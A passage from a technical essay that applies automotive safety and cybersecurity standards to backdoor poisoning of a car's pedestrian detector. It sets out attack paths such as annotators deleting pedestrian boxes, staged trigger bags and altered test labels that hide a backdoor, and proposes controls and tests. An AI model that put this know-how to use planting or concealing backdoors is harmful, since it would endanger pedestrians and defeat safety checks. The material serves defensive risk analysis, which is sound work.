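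Analysts who agree about the storage, the keys and the software could therefore still choose any of the four ratings. A company will choose "very low" if it reasons that nobody has ever done this, and "high" if it imagines a disgruntled engineer with a downloaded program.

### Which attacker to rate

Breier and Hou recommend rating the follower, because vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade and attack methods spread in that time. Their advice needs adjusting for poisoning, because an attacker can try a new hardware attack on a ten-year-old car but can't poison a training run that has already finished. If a manufacturer never retrains its detector, only methods that existed during training matter. The detector in the running example is retrained every month, so each run is exposed to any method published by then, and rating the follower is the safer choice.

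Smart card evaluators have a neater solution. As Breier and Hou describe, they score the effort of inventing an attack and proving that it works separately from the effort of repeating it on another card. ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't make this distinction, but an analyst can record both scores. For an outsider at the ingest storage, they would be 31 for inventing the attack and 12 for repeating it. Anyone monitoring new research under clause 8 can then see that a single publication would raise the path's feasibility rating from very low to high.

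Breier and Hou also award no points for a component's resistance until there is evidence of the required quality, and a description of the countermeasure isn't evidence. They mention a shuffling technique that was meant to stop a chip from leaking secrets but leaked through the way it generated the shuffled order.

If this rule were applied to the pipeline, a contractor's assurance that two people label every image would earn no points, but the share of planted errors its annotators catch in hidden test images could earn some. Code review in the training cluster would not earn its 13 points until reviewers had caught some deliberately wrong changes. The rule is strict, and a new project would start with alarming ratings, but it gives the people responsible for a control a reason to test it.

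### Complaints from practice

*A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment* (Greiner, Massierer and colleagues, 2022) describes a large automotive supplier's first months of using ISO/SAE 21434. One limitation it discusses is that realistic and consistent feasibility ratings are hard to get. According to Breier and Hou's summary of the findings, the attack-potential approach often gives unrealistic results, and analysts interpret the window of opportunity in very different ways.

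Two analysts could easily rate the annotator in the running example differently. One may reason that the annotator logs in every working day, so the window of opportunity is unlimited and scores 0. The other may reason that images of the bag rarely reach any one annotator, so the window is difficult and scores 10. With the other factors unchanged, the first score gives a sum of 7 and high feasibility, and the second gives a sum of 17 and medium feasibility.

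Published studies vary just as much. Kühr and colleagues define the window of opportunity as the distance between the attacker's equipment and the car, from under 10 centimeters to "remote", and leave out elapsed time. Distance is a sensible measure for someone shining a laser at a camera, but it is almost no help in rating an annotator. Kamtam and colleagues (2025), in *WOLVES*, estimate the window by simulation instead of expert judgment, partly because the factor doesn't separate remote attacks from physical ones.

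Analysts also combine steps differently, and this alone moved the three-step path in the earlier worked example from high to very low feasibility. Yang and colleagues rate the whole path by its hardest step, whereas Unger and colleagues add the scores for each step. Adding seems fairer when one person has to carry out every step, but it counts the same expertise twice and makes a path look harder if the analyst divides it into more steps.

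*PSP Framework* (2023) blames fixed weights, which it says can't be adapted to vehicle networks and can produce misleading results. This criticism applies only to companies that copy the standard's example values, since the standard allows others. Greiner and colleagues propose modified scales. A company that rates hundreds of attack paths would probably benefit from a scale that suits its products. But customers and suppliers could misread its ratings, because one company's "medium" may be another's "low". The interface agreement should therefore require suppliers to provide the level for each factor as well as the final rating.

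### How TARA 2.0 treats expert judgment

Benyahya, Collen and colleagues (2025), in *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, found that six of the seven steps of an ordinary TARA depend on expert opinion. Their revised method keeps the experts but adds a number for how objective the experts' judgment is:

O = (c + r + m + p) / 4

Here c is the experts' certainty, r is peer review (whether one group did the analysis or several), m is the use of measurable tools, and p is impartiality. The experts give each a value between 0 and 1. The analysts then plot every attack path in three dimensions, by impact, feasibility and objectivity. They first treat the paths with high impact, low effort and high objectivity.

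The demonstration used an architecture for driverless public transport. The two attack paths worked out in detail both scored 1 for peer review because several experts took part, and 0.5 for impartiality because the experts came from vehicle manufacturers. A satellite-navigation spoofing attack scored higher for certainty than a privacy attack because researchers have documented spoofing better.

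The index usefully records who made a judgment and how sure they were, but it doesn't measure disagreement. If one group rated staged bags as very low and another as medium, peer review would still score 1 because two groups had taken part. The experts also assess their own impartiality, the quality a biased expert is least able to judge.

The order of priority is a more serious problem for poisoning, because the method ranks poorly understood attacks below well-documented ones. Nobody knows whether a few dozen staged images would be enough to poison a large training set, so the experts' certainty about that path should be low. Low certainty is a good reason to fund an experiment, but the method makes one less likely by lowering the path's priority.

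Benyahya and colleagues also change the scale. They score each factor from 0 to 3, which removes the 13-point jump between one month and six. They add a sixth factor for the level of automation because they argue that an attack is less likely to succeed if a person can take over. In their example, the spoofing attack's feasibility rises from medium to high if the vehicle has no human fallback. For the pedestrian detector, an attentive driver might well brake when the car doesn't, which would reduce the harm but wouldn't make the backdoor harder to plant.

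A simpler way to handle disagreement is to have two teams rate an attack path separately and compare their levels factor by factor. If only their levels for the window of opportunity differ, the teams can discuss that factor. Breier and Hou haven't measured how consistently analysts apply their method and leave a study with independent teams to future work. Poisoning would be a good subject for that study.

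### Comparisons that don't need points

Some conclusions hold whatever values a company gives the levels. Breier and Hou say that one path dominates another if it can cause at least the same damage and is no harder on any of the five factors. Write the levels of a path P as

v(P) = (time, expertise, knowledge, window, equipment)

Path P′ dominates P if v(P′) ≤ v(P) in every position. The comparison uses only the order of the levels, so it works before anyone has assigned points.

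In the running example, the annotator who works alone needs up to a month, proficiency, no new information, easy access and standard equipment. This path dominates most of the others:

| Other path | What makes it harder than the annotator's |
|---|---|
| Engineer who changes the training code | Expertise |
| Compromised labeling model | Expertise, knowledge |
| Altered files in ingest storage | Expertise, knowledge |
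| Replaced model file, with a stolen token | Expertise, knowledge |
| Bags on collection routes | Time, expertise, knowledge, window |

The annotator's path would still be at least as feasible as these five if a company replaced every value in Annex G, provided that a harder level never scored fewer points. An outsider's attack on the cluster through an open dashboard is an exception. It is harder than the annotator's in time, expertise and knowledge, but its window of opportunity is unlimited, so which of the two is more feasible depends on the point values.

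Dominance doesn't settle disagreements about the levels themselves. If someone showed that a month of deletions is too short, the annotator's time would rise to six months, and the annotator's path would no longer dominate the engineer's. Dominance can also change when the company adds controls, so the company should fix the dominating path first and then compare the rest again.

### How AI tools change time and expertise

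Analysts rate elapsed time against what experts know on the day of the rating, and the expertise an attack requires also depends on that knowledge. An AI tool that writes attack code or searches leaked files for credentials can therefore reduce both the time and the expertise required, even if the pipeline has not changed.

The break-in at Hugging Face is good evidence that AI tools help attackers get into systems, and the ByteDance intern says he used GPT to write his sabotage program. Neither case involved a working backdoor in a model, so the evidence that AI tools help with the poisoning itself is much weaker.

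An analyst could count an AI tool under expertise, because it supplies skill, or under equipment, because the attacker has to obtain it. Breier and Hou advise counting each consideration only once in a rating. A model that anyone can rent is standard equipment and scores 0, so its effect belongs under expertise and time. If a model's developer allows only selected organizations to use it, four points for specialized equipment seem reasonable until the model becomes generally available.

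The next table shows how much the illustrative ratings depend on human effort. It gives the ratings that would apply if AI tools lowered both the expertise required and the elapsed time by one level. Elapsed time stays the same where the attacker mostly waits for cars to pass or for images to arrive.

| Path and controls | Current sum | With AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Bags on collection routes | 30, very low | 27, very low |
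| Ingest storage, no extra controls | 18, medium | 12, high |
| Ingest storage, short-lived keys that work only from the company's network | 27, very low | 21, low |
| Annotator, with double labeling and random assignment | 24, low | 21, low |
| Outsider who plants a backdoor through an open dashboard | 30, very low | 14, medium |
| Engineer, with a separate release cluster and reviewed code | 33, very low | 17, medium |
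| Replaced model file, with signatures and a protected key | 50, very low | 35, very low |

The engineer's path changes a lot because 23 of its 33 points are for time and expertise. Code review added 13 points because it forced the attacker to spend months disguising a change, and an AI tool might do that in weeks. Reviewers can use such tools too, but the company would have to test whether they then catch more. Double labeling is less affected because it limits which images the annotator can reach, however skilled the annotator is. When two controls cost about the same, the one that restricts access is the safer investment.

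The size of the effect depends heavily on where the boundaries between time levels fall. Cutting an attack from five weeks to four lowers its score by 13 points, while cutting it from four weeks to eight days leaves the score unchanged. A general claim that AI makes attackers twice as fast therefore can't be converted into points without knowing how long the attack took before.

Feasibility ratings would be better based on measurements than on assumptions. Researchers could give people with different levels of skill the same public pedestrian detector and a small poisoning budget, let half of them use AI agents, and record how many hours each person takes to get a hidden backdoor working. This would also produce the comparable data that Schröder and Breier lacked.

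Official guidance is at an early stage, with a draft prepared by a working group. The catalog entry for ISO/IEC 26160, ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, describes a planned document on evaluating the security of AI functions, with AI-specific notes on ISO/IEC 18045, the source of the attack-potential approach. The entry mentions neither poisoning nor attack potential. Because ISO/SAE 21434 has its own example values, new notes on ISO/IEC 18045 wouldn't automatically change how carmakers add up attack-potential points.

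## From cybersecurity goals to safety goals

A feasibility rating indicates how much effort an attack takes. The safety engineers responsible for emergency braking also need to know which of their requirements the attack would violate, and what the people who run the pipeline have to do about it. Pavlitska and colleagues come close to linking attacks to these requirements and duties with their joint HARA and TARA. Their workflow is a useful starting point for the pedestrian detector, although it stops covering the training pipeline early on.

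### A joint analysis of camera perception

The analysis covers cars that drive themselves at least part of the time (level 3 or higher on SAE's scale of driving automation). It starts from five known limitations of neural networks, not from the car's components, and has six steps:

1. Both analyses use one item definition, the camera perception module.
2. For the HARA, the analysts work out how each limitation could make the module fail. For the TARA, they choose assets and give each one a security goal.
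3. They derive hazards from the failures and threat scenarios from the assets.
4. They rate each hazard for severity, exposure and controllability, and each threat for impact and feasibility.
5. They turn these ratings into ASILs and risk levels.
6. They set a safety goal for each hazard and choose a treatment for each threat.

The table pairs the hazards with some of the threats:

| Limitation of the network | Hazard in the HARA | Example of a threat in the TARA | Risk level of the threat |
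|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | It fails to detect objects in unfamiliar conditions, and the car crashes | Someone puts an unfamiliar object in front of the car | High |
| Efficiency | Its results arrive too late to brake or steer | Flickering lights slow it down | Medium |
| Explainability | Developers can't find its hidden failures | Someone causes errors that nobody can trace | Medium |
| Plausibility | It reports false obstacles, and the car swerves or brakes | Someone inserts objects with impossible shapes | Medium |
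| Robustness | Crafted inputs make it misclassify what it sees | Someone poisons the training images | High |

A hazard and a threat belong together if they come from the same limitation. This pairing works well for robustness, since a network that changes its answer when a few pixels change can fail by accident or because an attacker chose the pixels. It works less well for explainability: Pavlitska and colleagues say a lack of explainability isn't directly hazardous, but their HARA still lists it as a hazard.

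They also depart from ISO/SAE 21434 in two ways that matter to anyone copying the method. They rate impact, feasibility and risk as high, medium or low, so the results don't convert into risk values from 1 to 5. And they write the security goals in step 2, before identifying any threats, so a goal may not correspond to any rated risk.

### How the pipeline drops out

Pavlitska and colleagues list the training pipeline as an asset but set it aside because, they argue, the networks' limitations don't directly affect it. That may be true, but the pipeline can cause those limitations. They attribute some limitations to the networks' structure ("nature") and others to outside factors ("nurture"), such as biased data and poor labeling. Poor labeling can be deliberate, as when an annotator deletes the boxes around pedestrians.

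The other gap is in the safety goal for robustness, which covers adversarial manipulation "in sensor inputs or the environment" but doesn't mention training data. A patterned bag could arguably count as manipulation of the environment, but not if the attacker chose a pattern that is already popular and the pedestrian just happens to own the bag.

The TARA includes poisoning, and its recommended treatment, monitoring the integrity of the dataset, is sensible. But no safety goal depends on that monitoring, so a safety engineer could meet all five goals without asking whether anyone does it. Training the network on attacked images, the usual treatment for poor robustness, wouldn't help much either, because the problem with a backdoored network is that it has correctly learned a false rule, not that it is oversensitive to small changes.

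Adding "training data" to the safety goal would close this gap but leave others, such as tampered code. It is better to leave causes out of the safety goal. "Brake for pedestrians" applies whether the detector fails because of fog, a software error or mislabeled training data, and the TARA can list the deliberate causes.

### A safety goal for the pedestrian detector

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians with machine learning, identifies two hazards. The car might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake when it shouldn't, which is called ghost braking. One system requirement covers both: the car must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

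For the running example, two safety goals are clearer: the car brakes for a pedestrian on a collision course, and it doesn't brake hard without a reason. The first goal gets these illustrative grades:

- **Severity:** S3, because a car at town speed can kill a pedestrian.
- **Exposure:** E4, because people cross in front of cars on almost every trip through a town.
- **Controllability:** C2, because most drivers who are watching the road would see the pedestrian and brake.

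*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes a quick way to find the ASIL by adding the three numbers. The maximum sum, 10, gives ASIL D. The sum here is 9, so the first safety goal has ASIL C.

Controllability is the most debatable grade. Emergency braking matters most when the driver isn't watching the road, and a driver who is looking at a phone can't prevent the crash, which suggests C3. But this situation is also rarer. If a pedestrian crosses in front of a distracted driver only a few times a year, exposure is E2, the sum is 8 and the result is ASIL B. Combining E4 with C3 would give ASIL D, but that assumes drivers are distracted on almost every trip. The analysts should grade the cases with an attentive and a distracted driver as separate hazardous events and give the safety goal the higher ASIL, which is C.

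### What the TARA can take over

Severity carries over directly because analysts have to derive the safety impact rating from ISO 26262, as Abouelnaga and Jakobs point out. S3 corresponds to severe, S2 to major, S1 to moderate and S0 to negligible. Yang and colleagues note that assessing impact takes only a high-level understanding of how the system is used, so the safety team can supply this rating early.

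Exposure and controllability have no such counterpart. The following illustrative table assumes high feasibility throughout, as for an annotator who works alone and can add false boxes as easily as delete real ones:

| Hazardous event | Grades | ASIL | Safety impact | Risk value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car misses a pedestrian in town while the driver is watching | S3, E4, C2 | C | Severe | 5 |
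| A driverless version of the car misses a pedestrian in town | S3, E4, C3 | D | Severe | 5 |
| The car brakes hard for nothing in traffic | S2, E4, C3 | C | Major | 4 |
| The car misses a pedestrian with the patterned bag while the driver is watching | S3, E1, C2 | None, quality management is enough | Severe | 5 |

Removing the driver raises the ASIL from C to D but leaves the risk value at 5. Missing a pedestrian and ghost braking both have ASIL C, but their risk values differ because the severity differs. (*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* rates ghost braking slightly less severe than a missed pedestrian, and much harder for the driver to control.)

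The last row shows why an ASIL is a poor guide to security priorities. As an accident, a failure that affects only people with one rare bag hardly matters. But an attacker can give the bag to a chosen victim, so the risk value is the highest possible. A careful safety engineer wouldn't divide situations so finely, since almost any event looks rare if described narrowly enough, but someone who plants a backdoor deliberately limits the failure to a narrow situation.

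The risk value can also change while the ASIL stays the same. The risk falls if the contractor introduces double labeling and rises if someone publishes a better poisoning method. Neither affects how badly a car would injure a pedestrian or how often people cross the road, which are factors in the ASIL.

### From the safety goal to four requirements

The car fails to brake if the deployed detector d doesn't report the pedestrian. To find out what could make it fail, the analysts can write down how the company produces it:

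d = K( T(x, y, c, θ₀) )

Here x stands for the recordings, y for the labels, c for the training code and settings, and θ₀ for the network's parameters at the start of training. T is the training run and K is the conversion to the vehicle's chip. An attacker who wants to change d before it reaches the car has to change one of these inputs, interfere with T or K, or replace the result.

The cybersecurity goal is therefore to protect the integrity of the deployed detector from the first recording to installation in the car. It belongs to the threat scenario in which an attacker plants a backdoor, and it supports both safety goals. The manufacturer can derive one requirement for each stage, with a test that shows whether the requirement works:

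| Stage | What it protects | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection fleet | x | Accept only recordings with a valid signature from a company car, and limit how many training images come from any one place | Submit altered recordings and see whether the pipeline rejects them |
| Labeling environment | y | Let no single person or program decide whether a pedestrian has a box, and reject labels that changed after approval | Plant images with missing boxes and count how many the annotators correct |
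| Training cluster | c, θ₀, T | Run releases only with reviewed code, libraries and starting networks, on machines that the people who write the code can't change | Submit a harmless but wrong change and see whether it reaches a release run |
| Model registry | K, d | Install only a converted detector that two people have approved and signed | Try to install a detector with one altered parameter |

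These requirements don't fully prevent staging, because an attacker can stage scenes in many places. If the manufacturer accepts the remaining risk because no one has shown that staging works, it should record a cybersecurity claim and check it against new research.

The manufacturer can also follow the links in reverse. If an image with a planted error gets through labeling uncorrected, tracing the failed requirement back to the braking goal shows that it concerns an ASIL C function. Without that link, the same result might look like an ordinary problem with a contractor's quality.

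### Cybersecurity assurance levels

The cybersecurity assurance level (CAL) specifies how thoroughly the manufacturer has to work on the requirements. Wooderson (2026) explains in *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* that the manufacturer determines a CAL for each cybersecurity goal, and that the requirements under that goal inherit it. If a component has several requirements, its developers work to the highest CAL among them. A low CAL reduces the depth of the work, but all the obligations of ISO/SAE 21434 still apply.

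Annex E of the 2021 standard has four cybersecurity assurance levels. ISO/SAE PAS 8475, the specification that develops the concept, will probably have three. Lightman (2025), who co-chairs the project, calls them basic, intermediate and advanced in *Overview of PAS 8475*. Higher levels can require additional activities, more depth, more formality and more independent reviewers.

Wooderson proposes rules for who may carry out a cybersecurity assessment. At CAL2, the assessor must not report to the same direct superior as the team that did the work, as in a safety assessment for ASIL C. At CAL3, the assessor must be independent of the department's management, resources and release authority, as for ASIL D. If the detector's cybersecurity goal is assigned CAL3, the assessor for that goal must be more independent than the assessor for the detector's ASIL C safety goal.

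According to Lightman, a CAL should be based on stable factors and not on risk, because risk can change over time. This is sensible because, if the CAL followed the risk value, good controls would lower the risk, which would justify less thorough work, and the controls might then get worse.

Wooderson expected PAS 8475 in early 2026, but it is late. The draft, ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles* (2026), is dated July, and in late November BSI's list of current projects, *Safety and security of electrical and electronic components in road vehicles*, still showed the specification at the approval stage. Until it is published, manufacturers have only the short Annex E to work from.

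### Why the attack vector fits a pipeline poorly

In the Annex E example, the CAL depends on the impact and the attack vector. Breier and Hou show that physical attacks always get the lowest CAL for their impact. When the impact is severe, a physical attack gets CAL2, while a network attack gets CAL4.

Giving physical attacks a lower CAL than network attacks makes some sense in a vehicle, because an attacker who needs to touch a car can usually reach only a few. In the pipeline, it gives odd results. Leaving bags beside a road and deleting boxes through a browser both aim to put the same backdoor in every car. Yet a separate goal for the fleet would get CAL2 because the first attack is physical, while a goal for labeling would get CAL4 because the second uses a network.

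The CAL also depends on where the analysts measure the attack vector from. If the contractor moves its annotators to a closed office where they work on local machines, the attack vector becomes local or physical and the CAL falls, even though a malicious annotator can still delete the same bounding boxes. If the analysts measure from the car instead, every attack in the pipeline is a network attack, because the poisoned detector arrives over the internet as an update.

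Breier and Hou also found the attack vector uninformative for attacks on chips, and replaced it with what they call leverage. Leverage is local if the effect stays within one unit, and extended if the attacked asset is the same in many units or the attack defeats a check on which other protections depend. For a severe impact with local leverage, a supplier's summary of a security evaluation is enough evidence of resistance. If the leverage is extended, the evidence has to be test results that the analysts can review.

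The method excludes supply-chain manipulation, but leverage suits a training pipeline well. Every customer's car has the same detector, so each of the four stages has extended leverage and needs tested controls. Leverage also accounts for fleet size, which the impact rating does not include. A manufacturer that has to use Annex E can get a similar result by writing one cybersecurity goal for the whole pipeline and assigning it the highest CAL that any of the attack vectors would give.

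### Targeted attack feasibility

Targeted attack feasibility (TAF) is the feasibility rating that should remain after the controls are in place. In Lightman's example, a customer buys a component that will sit behind a secure gateway. The customer specifies TAF 1 for the component's communication path, meaning that the supplier's measures must reduce attack feasibility to medium. The customer doesn't have to disclose the design of the rest of the system, and the supplier can choose how to reach the target.

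This arrangement would work well for labeling. The manufacturer could require that an attack in which an annotator deletes boxes have a feasibility rating of low or below, without telling the contractor how it trains the detector. The contractor could meet this requirement with double labeling or some other method, and keep its rules for assigning images confidential.

All stages need the same target, because a very low rating at the registry helps the manufacturer little if the labeling contractor only has to reach medium. If the impact is severe, a target of low at every stage gives a risk value of 3.

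Analysts can rate the same controls very differently, so a one-word target is easy to meet on paper. The contract should therefore name the attacker, state the assumed level for each factor and require a test. For instance, the contractor might have to correct at least 95 of 100 planted images with missing boxes. The draft of PAS 8475 covers TAF only in an informative annex, so a supplier has to meet a target only if the contract requires it.

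### Datasets in ISO/PAS 8800

Safety has its own document for machine learning, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) observes that this shifts the focus of safety work from the implementation to the data and tools. An attacker in the pipeline would try to change the same data and tools.

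ISO/PAS 8800 describes a life cycle for datasets. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers set requirements for a dataset, design and build it, analyze its safety, verify and validate it, and then manage and maintain it. They also trace every safety requirement on the AI system to the corresponding dataset requirements and back. For example, if the pedestrian detector has to recognize people who carry large objects, the dataset might need 5,000 labeled images of people with bags, boxes and umbrellas.

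*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* identifies completeness and independence as important properties of a safe dataset. An annotator who deletes bounding boxes can damage completeness even though the set still contains 5,000 images of people carrying things, because some of those people no longer have a box. Integrity should therefore be a separate dataset requirement, with the labeling requirement from the TARA linked to it.

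Developers who look for accidental errors may also draw the wrong conclusion from a low error rate. If 100 of a million images have missing boxes, the error rate of 0.01% seems excellent. Accidental errors at that rate would probably be scattered over many kinds of pedestrians, but an attacker's 100 errors could affect every image of someone with the patterned bag.

None of the document's clause headings mentions cybersecurity, and ISO's table of related publications includes ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 but not ISO/SAE 21434. The scope covers output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. A backdoor could count as a systematic error, since it produces the same failure every time the trigger appears, but developers who look only for mistakes won't consider who might gain from planting one.

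The scope also excludes the development of AI elements that aren't part of the vehicle, and ISO gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI. A labeling model falls into both categories, even though it may propose every box the detector learns from. Clause 15 covers confidence in development frameworks and tools, so a safety engineer could use it to justify checks on the training software. But confidence in a library applies only to the version someone examined, so the fingerprint checks on the cluster are still necessary.

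*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* leaves encryption and secure transmission to future work, so a manufacturer that follows it still needs a TARA to cover deliberate changes to the data. The next version of ISO/PAS 8800 may divide safety and security work better. ISO has listed the current version for revision since February 2026, and BSI lists a two-part successor, ISO 8800, as a proposal.

### When the test data are poisoned too

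A safety argument for a neural network depends heavily on test results, because nobody can read the rules the network has learned. The tests compare the detector's output with labels. If the same contractor labels the training images and the test images, one annotator can change both sets of labels.

Suppose the test set contains 50,000 pedestrians, of whom 100 carry the patterned bag. A sound detector misses 2% of pedestrians whether or not they have the bag. A backdoored detector also misses 2% of the others, but misses everyone with the bag. The results depend on the test labels:

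| Detector | Correct test labels | Boxes deleted around people with the bag |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Misses 1,000 of 50,000 (2.0%) | Misses 998 of 49,900 (2.0%), with 98 apparent false alarms |
| Backdoored | Misses 1,098 of 50,000 (2.2%) | Misses 998 of 49,900 (2.0%), with no apparent false alarms from the bag |

The clean detector scores slightly better than the backdoored one when the test labels are correct, but worse when they are altered, because the test then counts a false alarm each time the clean detector finds a person carrying the bag. A developer who chose between the detectors by their scores on the altered labels would release the backdoored one.

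Keeping training and test data separate in the usual sense doesn't prevent this. In *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility*, Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues propose 50 audit requirements, based partly on ISO 26262. One requirement, highly recommended at every ASIL, is that the training, test and evaluation datasets be independent. They tried it out on a traffic-sign classifier by checking the documents, the code and the contents of the datasets. The classifier passed because the three datasets didn't overlap.

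Checking the training and test datasets for shared scenes is worthwhile because nearly identical frames from one video in both would make the results look too good. But datasets with no shared scenes can still have the same annotators, labeling model and storage account, so an attacker who compromises one of these could tamper with both datasets. Protecting against this requires different people and systems for each dataset.

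Alagarswamy and colleagues also tested the classifier under difficult conditions. Its accuracy was 79% in simulated heavy rain and 21% when an attack altered the pixels, well short of the 90% they required. Testing with attacked images is useful, but it too assumes that the labels are correct.

The manufacturer should have another contractor label at least part of the test set, and store that part where neither the labeling company nor the training engineers can change it. The manufacturer can also test the car on a closed track with dummies. The testers know where each dummy is, so they need no annotators. If the car detects the dummy in 3,000 independent trials without a miss, the testers can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. That figure applies only to the clothes, bags and conditions used in the trials, so the testers should vary these widely.

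### Two networks, one training set

Engineers often protect a critical function by implementing it twice. ISO 26262 lets them split an ASIL C requirement between two redundant parts, one developed to ASIL B and the other to ASIL A, if the parts are sufficiently independent. If two pedestrian detectors each miss 1% of people and their errors are independent, both miss the same person 0.01% of the time.

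Two networks trained on the same poisoned data can fail at the same time. In the umbrella experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the same deleted boxes planted the backdoor in both detectors. Their separate miss rates imply that, if a car ran both on the same frames, both would miss the person in at least 98.5% of them. In the lane experiment by Han and colleagues, four models of different designs also all learned the false rule from the same images. Using different network designs reduces accidental errors caused by the design, but not errors caused by the labels.

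Safety engineers call this a common cause failure. They usually look for shared power supplies, chips or software, so they may not think of an annotator. Redundant hardware has a similar weakness, because protection against random faults may not stop someone who causes faults on purpose. Breier and Hou note that researchers have successfully attacked lockstep microcontrollers, which run the same calculation twice and compare the results, even though the chips were certified to ASIL D.

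If two contractors label separate sets of images, one for each network, the annotator also has to influence the other contractor's work. For example, the attack might score 3 points for restricted knowledge of the other contractor's rules, 10 for a difficult window of opportunity, 4 for time and 3 for expertise. The total is 20, compared with 8 for an annotator who needs to poison only one set, so the feasibility falls from high to low.

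The networks might share more than labels. An engineer with access to a shared training cluster can still tamper with both networks, and so can the supplier of a pretrained network from which both started. The manufacturer has to check which of the inputs x, y, c and θ₀, and which training and conversion systems, the networks have in common. Separating everything would nearly double the cost of the pipeline. Separate labels and starting networks are probably the best place to begin, because outsiders handle both.

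A second network also puts the two safety goals in conflict. If the car brakes when either network reports a pedestrian, an attacker has to poison both to hide someone, but only one to cause ghost braking. If both networks have to agree, the reverse is true. A radar check that uses no trained network avoids the shared data, but it may not be able to tell a person from a harmless metal object, so letting it brake alone could cause more ghost braking.

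### Joint or separate analyses

The best reason to analyze safety and security together is that a control for one can cause problems for the other. A limit on training images from any one place makes it harder for an attacker to stage scenes, but it might also remove most images of the junction where pedestrians are in the greatest danger. Rejecting unsigned recordings might exclude an older group of test cars that collected most of the night scenes. Conversely, a safety team that wants to retrain quickly after a failure may ask for a shorter code review. If the safety and security teams work separately, either could approve such a change without seeing the harm.

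Keeping the HARA and TARA separate has practical advantages. Severity, exposure and controllability change slowly, but a single publication can change attack feasibility, so a joint document would need frequent revision. A TARA also describes how to attack the product, so a company has good reason to show it to fewer people than a HARA. The two analyses also require different skills, and someone who can judge whether a driver will brake in time may know nothing about stolen storage keys.

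*SaSeVAL* (2021) shows how security work can use a safety analysis without merging the two. In its example, a car receives a warning about road works ahead. If the warning fails and the car doesn't return control to the driver, workers could die, and the HARA rates this event ASIL C. The resulting safety goal becomes the objective for validation, and a higher ASIL can justify more testing. This is a good use of the ASIL as long as the rating applies to the whole safety goal. The ASIL of a narrow event, such as failing to detect a person carrying one particular bag, would justify no extra testing.

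Other guidance also keeps the two fields distinct but connected. PAS 11281 is a British code of practice on how security affects safety. Stroud (2026) explains in *PAS 11281* that the code covers the whole connected automotive ecosystem and recommends specific controls, whereas ISO/SAE 21434 covers road vehicles and gives general advice on managing risk. The wider scope is an advantage for a training pipeline, although the code dates from 2018 and is now under revision. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, a safety document for cars at levels 3 and 4, also includes cybersecurity considerations.

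Separate analyses with a fixed exchange of results are the better choice for the pedestrian detector. The method of Pavlitska and colleagues is similar, since they use one item definition but keep separate tables and ratings. They worked jointly but still left out the pipeline, because they had excluded it from the assets before rating anything. A complete list of assets matters more than whether the two teams share a document.

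The exchange should include at least the following:

- The safety team sends every hazardous event and its severity to the security team, which turns it into a damage scenario or records why no attacker could cause it.
- The security team sends back damage scenarios that the HARA lacks, such as a detector that fails only for people with one kind of bag.
- Both teams review any control that changes which data the detector learns from, how quickly the company can release a new version, or which parts count as independent.
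- The security team reports any suspected tampering with labels, test data or training systems immediately.

The last item needs a deadline and a named recipient. If the contractor finds in June that someone deleted boxes in March, the test results that support the braking goal may already be invalid, and the safety team has to decide whether the cars can keep using the detector.
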